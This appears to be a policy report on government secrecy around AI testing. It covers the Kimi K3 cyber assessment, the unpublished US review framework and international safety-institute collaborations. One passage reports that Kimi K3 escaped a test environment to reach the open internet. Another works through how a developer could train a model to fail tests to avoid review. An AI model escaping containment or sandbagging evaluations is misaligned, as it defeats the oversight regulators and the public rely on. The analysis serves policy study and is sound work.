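UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows what an agency can publish about a dangerous capability. The testers asked Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to build a working attack from each of 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

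The testers also built a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. Kimi K3 got through 17 of the 32 steps on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, with their safeguards switched off for the test. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks without human help if someone told it to and gave it initial access. They warned that their network had no defenders and that the model could trigger security alerts without penalty.

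Attackers could learn from this that Kimi K3 will help them, which is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, but not how to carry out a break-in. This probably added little danger, because Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model within days, and a criminal could find out whether it would help by asking it. Defenders learned that a free model could now break into a weak network, which gave them a reason to strengthen their own.

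The text gives only a group average for the leading American models, without saying which did best. There is a legitimate security reason for treating the two countries' models differently. Rival governments can already download and test the Chinese models, but detailed accounts of unreleased American models could show a spy which one is worth stealing. A less flattering explanation is that the reports on Chinese models mostly showed American companies ahead. Budd praised CAISI for this kind of comparison. Both motives fit what was published, so readers cannot tell from the reports alone which one explains it.

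Khanna complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although the Action Plan had called for them. The risk of misuse is a weaker explanation for this omission than for others, because knowing that a chatbot repeats the Communist Party's views does not help an attacker. A staff shortage, a change in priorities or a wish to avoid a diplomatic quarrel could each explain it.

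Outsiders can fill some of the gaps. Khanna cites a researcher who reported in August that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet. Outsiders can't do the same for a model that its developer has shown only to the government.

### A framework that few people have read

The June order also led to a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before their release. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the framework gives the government 30 days to examine a model before the public gets it.

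The administration classified the tests and the capability thresholds. It left the framework unclassified but did not publish it, and would not say who had read it or when companies would start using it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House then previewed the finished version with selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the framework was still not public.

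People disagree about how voluntary the framework is. A company can refuse to take part, at least formally, but one of the bills before Congress in December would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says this would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. If that is right, companies already treat the review as something close to a licence, and the case for publishing the rules is much stronger, because people normally expect to be able to read rules that bind them.

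### Why a government might hide its tests

Secrecy has advantages for a testing programme. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them, and the score then no longer shows how well the model can answer new questions. When a high score triggers a government review, a developer may instead be tempted to train the model to fail.

In an example with invented numbers, a model can solve half of all hacking tasks of a certain kind, and the government reviews any model that solves more than 40 per cent of its test. The developer has learned a quarter of the test's tasks. If it trains the model to fail those, the score is

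0.75 × 50% = 37.5%,

and the model escapes review. If the developer wants to impress customers and trains the model to solve those tasks, the score is

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 50% = 62.5%.

The model is equally dangerous in both cases. Keeping the tasks secret prevents both tricks, and keeping the threshold secret makes aiming just below it harder.

Test results can also be sensitive, because a hostile government can learn how to attack an American model from a report that a certain trick works against it. Budd wanted CAISI to publish but accepted that adversaries might steal American technology or use hidden instructions and corrupted training data to disrupt it. He also thought the NSA's expertise was critical. An agency with secret intelligence about foreign hackers can design more realistic tests than a civilian agency can, but it cannot publish tests that reveal that intelligence.

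The arguments for secrecy are strongest for test tasks and details of unrepaired weaknesses. They are weaker for thresholds, because a developer that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether its model needs a review. They hardly apply to procedural rules, such as how long a review lasts, who decides and how a company can challenge the decision. The administration seems to accept part of this distinction, since it left the framework unclassified. It therefore needs a reason other than classification to keep that document from the public.

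The Kimi K3 assessment also shows that testers can publish scores without revealing every question. It used both public and private tests and described the simulated network in general terms. An agency could do the same for American models after their release, when customers and attackers can already try them.

### Objections from left and right

The two legislators who wrote to the administration about CAISI came from different parties and had different complaints. Budd argued in June that published tests help American researchers and companies, and asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". In August, Khanna worried mainly that the government would misjudge Chinese models. He asked Lutnick to explain by 1 September why officials had blocked the reports and removed CAISI's leaders. Neither argued that secrecy would reduce public trust in the government.

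A coalition of 28 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked Trump in a letter on 9 September to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. They warned that a confidential framework "threatens to erode public trust" in the government's oversight of AI, and said Congress needed to see it before writing its own rules.

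The letter is good evidence of distrust among organised groups, because the groups that signed it disagree about most other questions of regulation. It is weaker evidence of public distrust, because the signatories predicted a loss of trust but did not measure one. Several of them also campaign for open government and would probably object to almost any secret rule. Most lean left or have no party leaning, so the coalition is broad but not politically balanced.

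The signatories accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts of the framework, but they asked for its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The dispute is therefore narrower than the public argument suggests. Both sides seem willing to keep the test questions secret, but they may disagree about the thresholds, which the government has classified and the signatories could count as standards.

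The coalition also complained that secrecy favours large companies. A developer that has read the framework can plan a release around the 30-day review and prepare the necessary documents, while one that hasn't could announce a release date before learning that the government expects to see the model first. The signatories feared that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would also let those companies shape the rules in their own favour.

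How much this hurts small developers depends on the threshold for review. If it covers only the world's most powerful models, most small companies will lose little, but neither they nor their potential investors can know this. The disadvantage is probably greatest for companies that publish their models for anyone to download, because they cannot withdraw a model if officials object afterwards. The government could remove much of this problem by privately telling any developer who asks whether a planned model is likely to need a review.

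### 132 pages of redactions

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes abuses of government power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued to get it. The White House's science office soon produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reported that officials had redacted almost everything. The pages revealed little beyond the involvement of the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein.

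Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, joked that conspiracy theorists might start to wonder what the government was hiding. Blacked-out passages raised the same kind of suspicion in the plane crash experiment, but those documents still contained a readable argument for the official explanation, while the government's pages contained almost nothing that could reassure anyone.

Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer on the case, called secret review "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". She expected the two sides to agree soon on a timetable for releasing more records, and they reached an agreement in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director, another part of the White House, later declined to produce key documents.

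The refusal probably did more damage to trust than the redactions, at least among people who followed the case. Someone who reads a redacted page can still believe that officials removed only what they had to. That is harder to believe when officials agree to a process and then withhold the most important documents. Judges in such cases may read disputed records in private, so they can test the government's reasons in a way that the public cannot. If a court read the framework and upheld the refusal, sceptics would have a better reason to accept the secrecy than the administration's word.

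### Who do the testers work for?

CAISI's director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Why he left is unclear. Khanna's letter states in one place that Fall resigned and in another that, according to public reports, the White House had ousted him. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the agency, by then renamed CAISSI, still had no permanent leader. Its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), although the agency is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. The article's title referred to concerns about the agency's independence.

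The testers report to the White House, which has interests in the results besides safety. It wants American companies to beat Chinese ones, and it has quarrelled with Anthropic, whose models the testers may have to judge. A harsh report on Anthropic or a favourable one on a rival company would invite suspicion, even if the tests were fair. Reporting to the White House does not prove that anyone changed a test result, and it could help if the president's advisers heard about a dangerous model sooner.

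The agency's reduced independence weakens the best defence of withholding, which is that the reviewer considers only hazard and outsiders know it. Staff who answer to a political office may apply that rule honestly, but outsiders have less reason to believe they do. Publishing the results would partly remedy this, because other researchers could check them regardless of whom the staff reported to. The administration reduced both the agency's independence and its publications within the same few months.

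### Did the halt itself cost trust?

It is hard to attribute distrust of the agency by November to the halt in particular, because many other events could also have caused it. The White House had removed Burns and the Commerce Department had deleted the testing agreements before June. Fall left after the halt, and the request to report to the White House came later still. That same summer, AI agents broke into real companies' systems, which would have increased demands for government oversight even if CAISI had published everything.

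The 28 organisations wrote about unpublished rules, not test results, and Protect Democracy sued over the same rules. The evidence that anyone minded the loss of test results comes mainly from critical press coverage and two letters by legislators. Counting the 28 organisations as objectors to withheld research would exaggerate the reaction, although people who distrust secret rules may well distrust secret results for the same reasons.

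Researchers could separate some of these causes by surveying four groups. One would read only a neutral description of the agency, the second would also read about the halt, the third about the removal of Burns, and the fourth about both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average trust on a 100-point scale was 60 in the first group, 56 in the second and 52 in the third. If the two effects added up, the fourth group would score 48. If it scored 40 instead, the halt would have lowered trust by 12 points among people who read about the removal, compared with 4 among those who didn't. The government could then regain some trust by appointing an independent head, even if it released no more test results.

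Such a survey could not show how foreign governments or scientists responded. A better sign of their response would be whether CAISI's partners still share unpublished results with it. The joint report on Kimi K3 shows that at least the British were still testing and publishing with CAISI six weeks after the reported halt.

### The position in December 2026

By December much of the activity had moved to another body, the "Super Intelligence Force". Trump announced it on 4 October, with the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as its leaders, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). It started work later that month and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

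On 3 December the task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and reports that they also set January dates for control standards and reviews by their boards. Auditors could replace some of the public information that CAISI no longer provides, but only if their contracts let them publish. If they report only to the companies and the task force, more people will see the evidence, but the public will learn no more than before.

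Some in Congress want to give the government's testers more power, which suggests that the year's events have not destroyed their confidence in the testers. Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

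This is some evidence that a testing body can survive a period of secrecy and political trouble, because legislators may decide to rebuild it. The evidence is far from conclusive, since none of the bills is law and their sponsors were also responding to AI incidents and public alarm. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, so even if it passed quickly, the current framework and the dispute over publishing it would last well into 2028.

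## Can international AI collaborations last if members cannot share results?

CAISI, the American agency that was reportedly told to stop publishing results in June 2026, helped found the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, when CAISI had a different name. The other founders were similar bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. In the Network's mission statement (2024), the ten members said they hoped to "catalyze a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety".

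According to Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, the Network's members also agreed to share research findings, domestic test results and technical tools "as appropriate". This wording lets each member withhold whatever it likes. The Network can therefore show how a collaboration fares when its members don't have to share.

### Three joint tests

The members have published accounts of three joint testing exercises.

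| Exercise | What the members tested | Members listed as taking part |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | One freely downloadable model, Llama 3.1 405B, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| Published February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages | All except the United States |
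| Third exercise | Whether AI agents leak sensitive information, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks | All except the United States |

In the first exercise, the testers mainly wanted to learn how to run a test together. They met every week and, as NIST notes, wrote down choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* acknowledges that two of the three question sets were probably too easy to tell good models apart.

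Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Testing models in different languages suits a large group because a British laboratory cannot easily judge whether a refusal in Korean or Kiswahili is adequate.

The third and largest exercise tested agents, which are models that plan a task and use software tools to complete it. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one model behaved safely in at most 57 per cent of tasks in any language and the other in at most 35 per cent. The highest rates in the earlier exercise, which used ordinary conversations, were about 99 per cent. The models and topics also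 differed, so the difference in safety between agents and ordinary conversations may be smaller than these figures suggest. The members also used other AI models to grade the agents, but these graders disagreed with human reviewers in 23 to 28 per cent of cases.

For the cyberattack part, testers from the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia ran two downloadable models on public sets of hacking problems. Other members helped read the transcripts. They found that faults in the test software had affected between 13 and 40 per cent of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may have been too low. Publishing this finding helps other testers and is of almost no use to an attacker.

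The Australian and British accounts do not explain why the United States is missing from the second and third exercises. The second came out three weeks after the change of president in January 2025, but much of the work was probably finished before the change. There is no sign that a dispute over withheld results kept the United States away. It was still in the Network in December 2025, when it hosted the Network's meeting in San Diego.

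### Does the Network avoid sensitive subjects?

The United States and the United Kingdom did more sensitive work without the other members. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, including its biological and hacking abilities. They published the results two days before the Network's launch. That autumn, they were also testing Llama on school mathematics with Singapore. In July 2026, the two governments again worked as a pair to assess how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks.

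This pattern is consistent with the Network choosing subjects that its members can safely share, but there are other explanations. A new group might sensibly start with easy exercises, and some members have few staff. UK AISI writes that the third exercise concentrated on methods because agent testing was still immature. The cyberattack part also shows that members can work on a dangerous subject when the models and questions are already public. They seem to avoid secret material more than sensitive subjects. They may also exchange some secrets privately, which would not appear in the published record.

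Thurnherr's paper, from March 2025, explains why the two governments might hold back. She asks whether sharing a piece of information would build trust, capacity or agreement, whether it belongs to a company, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or cause harm. She then sorts information into three groups:

- The British and American institutes should share testing standards, basic testing software, definitions of an AI incident and lessons about running an institute.
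- They should decide case by case on detailed test methods, early research, forecasts and the results of tests on released models.
- They should normally keep unreleased models, test results from before a release and reports of cyberattacks on AI companies from the Network, although they might share some of these with a close ally.

Most of what the Network has published belongs in the first group. The results of the third exercise belong in the second, and the members published them without naming the models, which probably made the results less awkward for the developers.

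Thurnherr worries about how companies would react to sharing, as well as about spies. The institutes depend on developers for access to unreleased models. If an institute passed a developer's secrets to nine other governments, the developer might stop cooperating, and the institute would have less to share with anyone. Excluding partners can therefore protect the collaboration's source of information. This argument would be weaker if a law required companies to give government testers access, as one of the bills before Congress would.

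The members have not settled how much to share. After their San Diego meeting, they agreed that tests should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable, but UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists "what information should be shared, and what should not" as an open question. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (July 2026), Canada's institute recommends openness by default, with different levels of detail for different readers. The public would learn a test's purpose, method and limits. Developers and trusted bodies, including the Network's members, could also learn how testers had defeated a model's safeguards.

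This would give smaller members something the public doesn't get, and so a reason to stay. The Canadian institute recommended this but described no case in which members had exchanged such methods.

### A new name and the same ten members

The Network changed its name in December 2025, replacing "safety" with "measurement, evaluation and science". The United Kingdom became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Measurement is also an easier subject for governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is, because they can agree on how to calculate a margin of error without agreeing on what to regulate.

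The American government now describes its membership in terms of national interest. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A government can stay in a joint project for such reasons even if it has little interest in sharing results.

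The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good testing practice, which builds partly on American guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still lists all ten members, including the United States, about a month after the reported halt to CAISI's publications.

The Network has survived a change of American government, a new name and a dispute over openness in its leading member. This is modest evidence that a collaboration can last without sharing its most sensitive results, but the Network is only two years old, and membership requires little from a government beyond staff time. A member disappointed with what it received would probably send fewer people to meetings long before it formally left.

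### What could rivals study together?

China does not belong to the Network. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines how countries that distrust each other could still work together, using the United States and China as its main example.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons could not go off without permission, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. American and Chinese scientists also write more AI papers together than scientists from any other pair of countries, although their governments have cooperated much less.

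Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks for a government that cooperates with a rival on AI safety. The research could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. It could help the rival catch up. It could reveal other national secrets, such as weak points in a power grid that researchers want to protect from AI attacks. The rival could also use the joint work to cause harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They then consider how these risks apply to four areas of research.

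| Area | What makes it safer to share | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, or ways to check a claim about an AI system | It usually confirms a fact without making a model more capable | Inspectors could learn about chips and security systems, or a rival could build in a way to cheat |
| Protocols, such as safety rules and definitions of an incident | They mostly write down what both sides already know | Governments could push for standards that favour their own companies |
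| Infrastructure, such as shared software and computers | Basic testing software contains few secrets | A rival could tamper with it or use the computers to build a dangerous system |
| Evaluations | Tests for bias or false statements reveal little | Methods that draw out dangerous abilities could help a rival improve its models |

They judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas, but they don't advise against the other two. The risk depends largely on the details. A joint set of test questions carries little risk, for instance, while a joint test of an unreleased model could give a rival access to the model and the computers it runs on.

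Testing methods are risky because the same technique can both measure a model and improve it. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products. A method that reveals how much information about weapons a model can provide could also help someone obtain that information.

Verification is particularly relevant to withheld research because it might let a country believe a claim without seeing the secrets behind it. Suppose two governments agree to limit how much computing power each can use to train a model. Each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would want to hand over its model. A device attached to the chips might record how much they computed but not what they computed. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let its members fly over each other's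 territory, but only with approved sensors that captured no more than a fixed level of detail.

Most of these tools are at an early stage, and a country that helped to design one could try to hide a backdoor in it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing them in public and paying people who find flaws. Openness improves security here, because neither side would rely on a checking tool that it could not examine.

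Their ranking is based on expert judgement, supported by examples rather than measurements. They also considered only the risks of each area and left the benefits for later work, so the research they rank as safest to share is not necessarily the most valuable. For example, two governments could agree on a definition of an AI incident and still refuse to tell each other about incidents.

### A laboratory that depends on companies

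Some researchers want governments to go further and build a joint laboratory. Many call it a "CERN for AI", but they disagree about what it would do. The Simon Institute counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects with that label, according to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Some would test companies' models, while others would build their own.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an international collaboration devoted to safety research, the "AI Safety Project". It would bring leading scientists together and give them engineers, a great deal of computing power and access to advanced models under agreements with the developers. The American and British governments would probably start it with AI companies and civil society groups. More countries would join later, so that governments around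 the world would recognise its research and act on it. The project would publish its safety findings, but members could own or cheaply license any commercially valuable inventions.

Getting access to models is one of its two main obstacles. A researcher who can examine a model closely might copy it or work out how to build another. Companies regard this knowledge as some of their most valuable property, so they may refuse to share enough of it. Ho and colleagues mention only briefly that such access could also spread dangerous technology. They give that danger much more prominence when discussing a separate "Frontier AI Collaborative", which would develop or acquire powerful AI and make it available to many countries.

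The other obstacle is that a joint laboratory could take safety researchers away from the companies where they can see new models being built and influence what happens to them. Ho and colleagues suggest letting researchers hold posts in both places. This would also help with access, but researchers with two employers would have to keep track of which information is confidential to each.

They propose limiting the project's membership, dividing information between teams and giving researchers only the access they need. Some work, such as designing tests, only requires sending questions to a model. Studying how a model works internally requires a copy, though an older one is often enough. These measures would reduce the danger, but limiting membership conflicts with the aim of getting many countries to trust the results. A government that had been refused membership would have to accept the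 project's safety advice without seeing the evidence for it.

Chatham House, a London research institute, adds that the laboratory would probably always be behind, because it would not control the most capable models and would learn about a new danger only after a company had discovered it and decided to share it. In particle physics, by contrast, CERN owns the machines that produce the results.

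### Two ways of keeping a laboratory's secrets

The Centre for Future Generations, a research group in Brussels, wants Europe to set up a laboratory to build its own AI models. The centre's *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, estimates that this would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years. The laboratory would have two levels of security. The lower level would contain most of the research, including studies of how models work, and staff could share much of it with universities and companies. The upper level would protect the most capable models, some defensive technology and a unit that collects reports of AI dangers and passes them to the governments concerned. Its security should stop criminal gangs, dishonest employees and most routine operations by foreign intelligence services. The laboratory could add a third level if its research became more valuable to thieves.

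*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a second report by the centre, applies the same division to countries. Full members would pay more, vote and have access to the upper level, while partial members would pay less and have access only to the lower level. The founders would be European countries and close partners such as Canada. A member that passed on technology without permission could lose its vote, access or membership.

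In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, proposes a coalition of companies and countries that would eventually build AI far more capable than people. The coalition would first develop computer centres secure enough to resist the most capable governments, then work on safety, and only then combine its members' knowledge of how to make AI more powerful. Otherwise, he argues, someone would probably steal what the members had just invented.

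| | Centre for Future Generations | Brundage |
|---|---|---|
| Who would join first | European countries and trusted partners | A small group of companies and countries |
| Order of work | Open and secret research side by side | Security first, then safety, then more powerful AI |
| Who would see secrets | Staff in the upper level, and full members that meet security standards | Staff who need them, possibly with different secrets for different teams |
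| How outsiders could check | Public safety assessments, progress reports and parts of internal audits | Public debate about risk, access for outside scientists and protection for whistleblowers |
| Military work | Some defensive programmes in the upper level | Undecided |

Both plans treat secrecy as a drawback. Petropoulos and colleagues would make it the exception and allow managers to end a programme whose staff hid information without a clear security reason. Brundage says a laboratory can keep its models secret without hiding the whole project. It can publish the design of its security so that outside experts can find mistakes. He also thinks a very secretive project could look like an attempt to race ahead, which would encourage other countries to race too.

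The European plan has clearer rules about who may see what, but most of the benefit may end up in the upper level as AI improves. A partial member might join when nearly all research was open and find five years later that it had no access to the important work. Members of Brundage's coalition would avoid some of this by agreeing on security before sharing much. But companies and governments would have to spend years on foundations while their competitors kept improving their models, and Brundage acknowledges that distrust between countries such as the United States and China could prevent an agreement.

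The European Commission has announced RAISE, an initiative to support the use of AI in science, and the Centre for Future Generations hopes it could become the research hub of a CERN for AI. However, Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of the large research centre Europe needs.

### How secrecy could break a joint project

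No joint AI laboratory of this size has operated long enough for anyone to know what makes members leave, so the risks below are inferences from the plans and from earlier collaborations.

Members could quarrel over access. Under the European plan, a partial member would help pay for a laboratory whose most important results it could not read. Countries may accept this if the terms are clear and the price is low. CERN itself has associate members with fewer rights. Quarrels are more likely when a country thinks it is a full partner and then discovers that it isn't, as the British did with American atomic research in 1946. Such a country might build its own laboratory and take its best scientists home. A project could reduce this danger by stating before anyone joins which kinds of research each member will see, and by letting members pay less if their access is later reduced.

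Voters could also ask what they were getting for their money. If European taxpayers paid the whole €30–35 billion, that would be roughly €70 for every person in the European Union. Unlike physicists who discover a new particle, safety researchers often have nothing to show the public when they succeed, so a finance minister would find such a project easy to cut. Brundage suggests publishing useful discoveries and selling some applications early, so that people benefit before the main work is finished. Petropoulos and colleagues think it is much more important for the public to know why the laboratory started a programme and whether it worked than how a team spent its travel budget.

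Scientists also need publications, because they get jobs and promotions largely through work that other people can read. The European plan's programmes would last five to seven years, so a young researcher in the upper level could finish one with almost nothing to show another employer. AI companies often keep their staff's work secret as well, but they can pay far more. The joint laboratory might therefore lose its best people first, and its members would then have less reason to keep funding it.

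A laboratory could ease the effects of secrecy by publishing the general methods from a secret project, letting an expert panel certify a researcher's unpublished work, or releasing papers later with their original dates, as American physicists did after the Second World War. Moving researchers between the open and secret levels every year or two would also help, but each person who moves would take some secrets with them, at least in memory.

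Other countries could suspect the laboratory of military work. The European plan's upper level might include automated cyber defence and "intelligence gathering". These tools could be meant for defence, but outsiders would find that hard to confirm because they are dual-use. Brundage would like government spies and hackers to test his coalition's defences, and admits that their involvement could make it look as if national security agencies had taken over. He has not decided whether the coalition should exclude military projects or allow defensive ones.

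CERN avoids much of this suspicion by refusing military work and publishing its results. An AI laboratory could refuse military work more easily than it could publish its results, but that refusal is less convincing when nobody can inspect the laboratory. It might have to invite inspectors from non-member countries. They could check how teams used the computers without seeing the models themselves, if researchers can build working versions of the verification tools that Bucknall and colleagues describe.

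These problems could also reinforce each other. If the laboratory moved a project to the upper level, partial members would lose access, taxpayers would see less and scientists would publish less. A country already unhappy about one of these would more readily believe the worst about the others.

### How a leak could end one

Sharing more would ease most of these tensions, but, as Thurnherr points out, it would also raise the chance of a leak. As in the unilateralist's curse, the risk grows with the number of holders, and here it also grows with time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each government with access to a secret has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. If n governments have access for t years, the chance of at least one leak is

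1 − 0.98^(n × t).

With two governments, the chance of a leak is about 4 per cent over one year and 18 per cent over five. With ten, it rises to about 18 per cent over one year and 64 per cent over five. Members of a project meant to last for decades would have to assume that some of its secrets would get out.

The damage from a leak would depend on what leaked. Testers could replace leaked test questions, but a stolen model would be far worse because nobody could recall the copies. Juijn and colleagues expect a laboratory that costs billions to attract attackers with budgets of up to about $10 million, and they would limit employees' access to the models. Brundage would also consider dividing the knowledge among teams so that no single insider could hand over everything. But he recognises that this could make the project harder for outsiders to trust, because fewer insiders would know enough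 to confirm or deny its claims.

A member could also cause harm without leaking anything. It might use the shared computers to develop a weapon, or use a joint testing tool to attack another member's companies. The European plan would let the other members expel it. Expulsion would protect future research, but the member would keep what it had already learned.

After a serious leak, companies would probably withdraw their models, and governments would blame each other before they knew who was responsible. Spy scandals badly damaged atomic cooperation between the United States and the United Kingdom, although the two countries' intelligence alliance survived. An attack using a stolen model could end a joint laboratory within a few weeks, whereas excessive secrecy would probably weaken it over several years, leaving time to change the rules. Managers concerned mainly with the laboratory's survival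 will therefore tend to share too little, even where more sharing would improve the research.

This is a reason to give members different levels of access. All members could see a test's conclusions and the reasons for believing them, fewer could see the methods, and fewer still could have access to the model. A leak from the members with the least access would then do little harm, and they would still know enough to notice if the laboratory was wasting their money.

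### A collaboration built on public evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* avoids most of these problems because its contributors review research that is already available. The British government organised the first version, an interim report published in May 2024. Bucknall and colleagues record that 30 countries took part, including the United States and China, along with the European Union and the United Nations. A full edition followed in 2025, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. Bengio also co-wrote the papers by Bucknall and Ho, so the support those papers give to this kind of work is not independent of his.

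China and the United States could take part in the report without revealing secrets or giving each other access to models, and scientists in any country could look up the studies it cited. Bucknall and colleagues see the report as evidence that very different governments can work towards a shared scientific understanding of AI, but they warn that political pressure could distort such reports.

The same openness limits what governments can learn from the report. Its writers can review only what companies, testers and other researchers have published. If a developer has secret evidence that its models are speeding up AI research, the report will miss it or mention it only in general terms. Thirty governments could then endorse a careful summary that was already out of date. In 2023, Ho and colleagues noted the related difficulty that there was relatively little research on the risks of advanced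 AI, whereas a recent assessment by the United Nations' climate panel had drawn on about 14,000 scientific papers.

The 2024 list of countries shows that rivals could agree to start such a project, but not that their support would last. Comparing it with the list of governments that backed the 2026 edition would be a better test. Even if a country had dropped out, that would not prove that withheld research was the reason, because the report does not depend on secret results. A new government might object to the report's conclusions or care less about international cooperation. If every country stayed, that would be encouraging, but it would be weak evidence that a laboratory could last if its members had to share expensive computers and dangerous models.

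Publishing results openly also removes one reason for a government to stay in a collaboration. A country that stopped supporting the safety report could still read the next edition, whereas a country that left CERN would lose the use of its machines.

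## How do governments and research institutions weigh security against trust?

Governments and research institutions already have rules for deciding what to publish. Nearly all of these rules cover the harm a publication could do, but few cover the trust an institution would lose by withholding it. A reader who objects to a decision usually has nobody to appeal to.

| Rule | Who decides | Test | Does trust count? | Can anyone appeal? |
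|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive on federally funded research (1985) | The funding agency | Does national security require classification? | Only as the value of free exchange among scientists | The directive names no route |
| US policy on high-risk biology (2026) | The funding agency, advised by a review body | Could the work make a disease or toxin more dangerous and cause serious harm? | Not in the test | The policy names no route |
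| UK AISI | Officials | Are the details proprietary, sensitive or important to national security? | Indirectly, if someone requests the information | Yes, to a regulator and then a tribunal |
| State AI laws in the US | The developer | Is a redaction necessary to protect secrets or safety? | In California's stated aims, but not in the test | Readers have no route |
| EU code of practice | The developer, under a regulator | Would details weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets? | Not in the test | Only for documents the regulator holds |
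| Company review | Managers | Varies, and is often unpublished | The company's reputation does | Only inside the company |

### Open unless classified

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that Soviet-bloc spies were collecting useful technology from universities. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study found that a lot of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open publication had contributed little to the loss. In 1985, President Reagan issued a directive titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*.

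The directive covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists would normally publish. An agency that wants to keep such results secret must classify them, and it must decide whether to do so before it awards the grant. It must also review its grants periodically. It cannot restrict publication of unclassified research unless a statute allows it.

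A researcher therefore knows the terms before accepting the money, and officials cannot simply ask the researcher to remove an awkward paragraph. This openness had a practical purpose, which was to keep the confidence of scientists. A statement from the same month in the Reagan Library (1985) describes widespread concern that controls on sensitive technology could restrain the exchange of scientific information. Neither document argues that secrecy would damage the public's confidence in the government.

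Some scientists were less reassured after reading the details. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* argues that a loophole in the directive and its covering memo still let the administration exert control. The rule has lasted, though. The Defense Department later confirmed it in a memo reproduced in AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*, and Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021) still used the definition in 2025.

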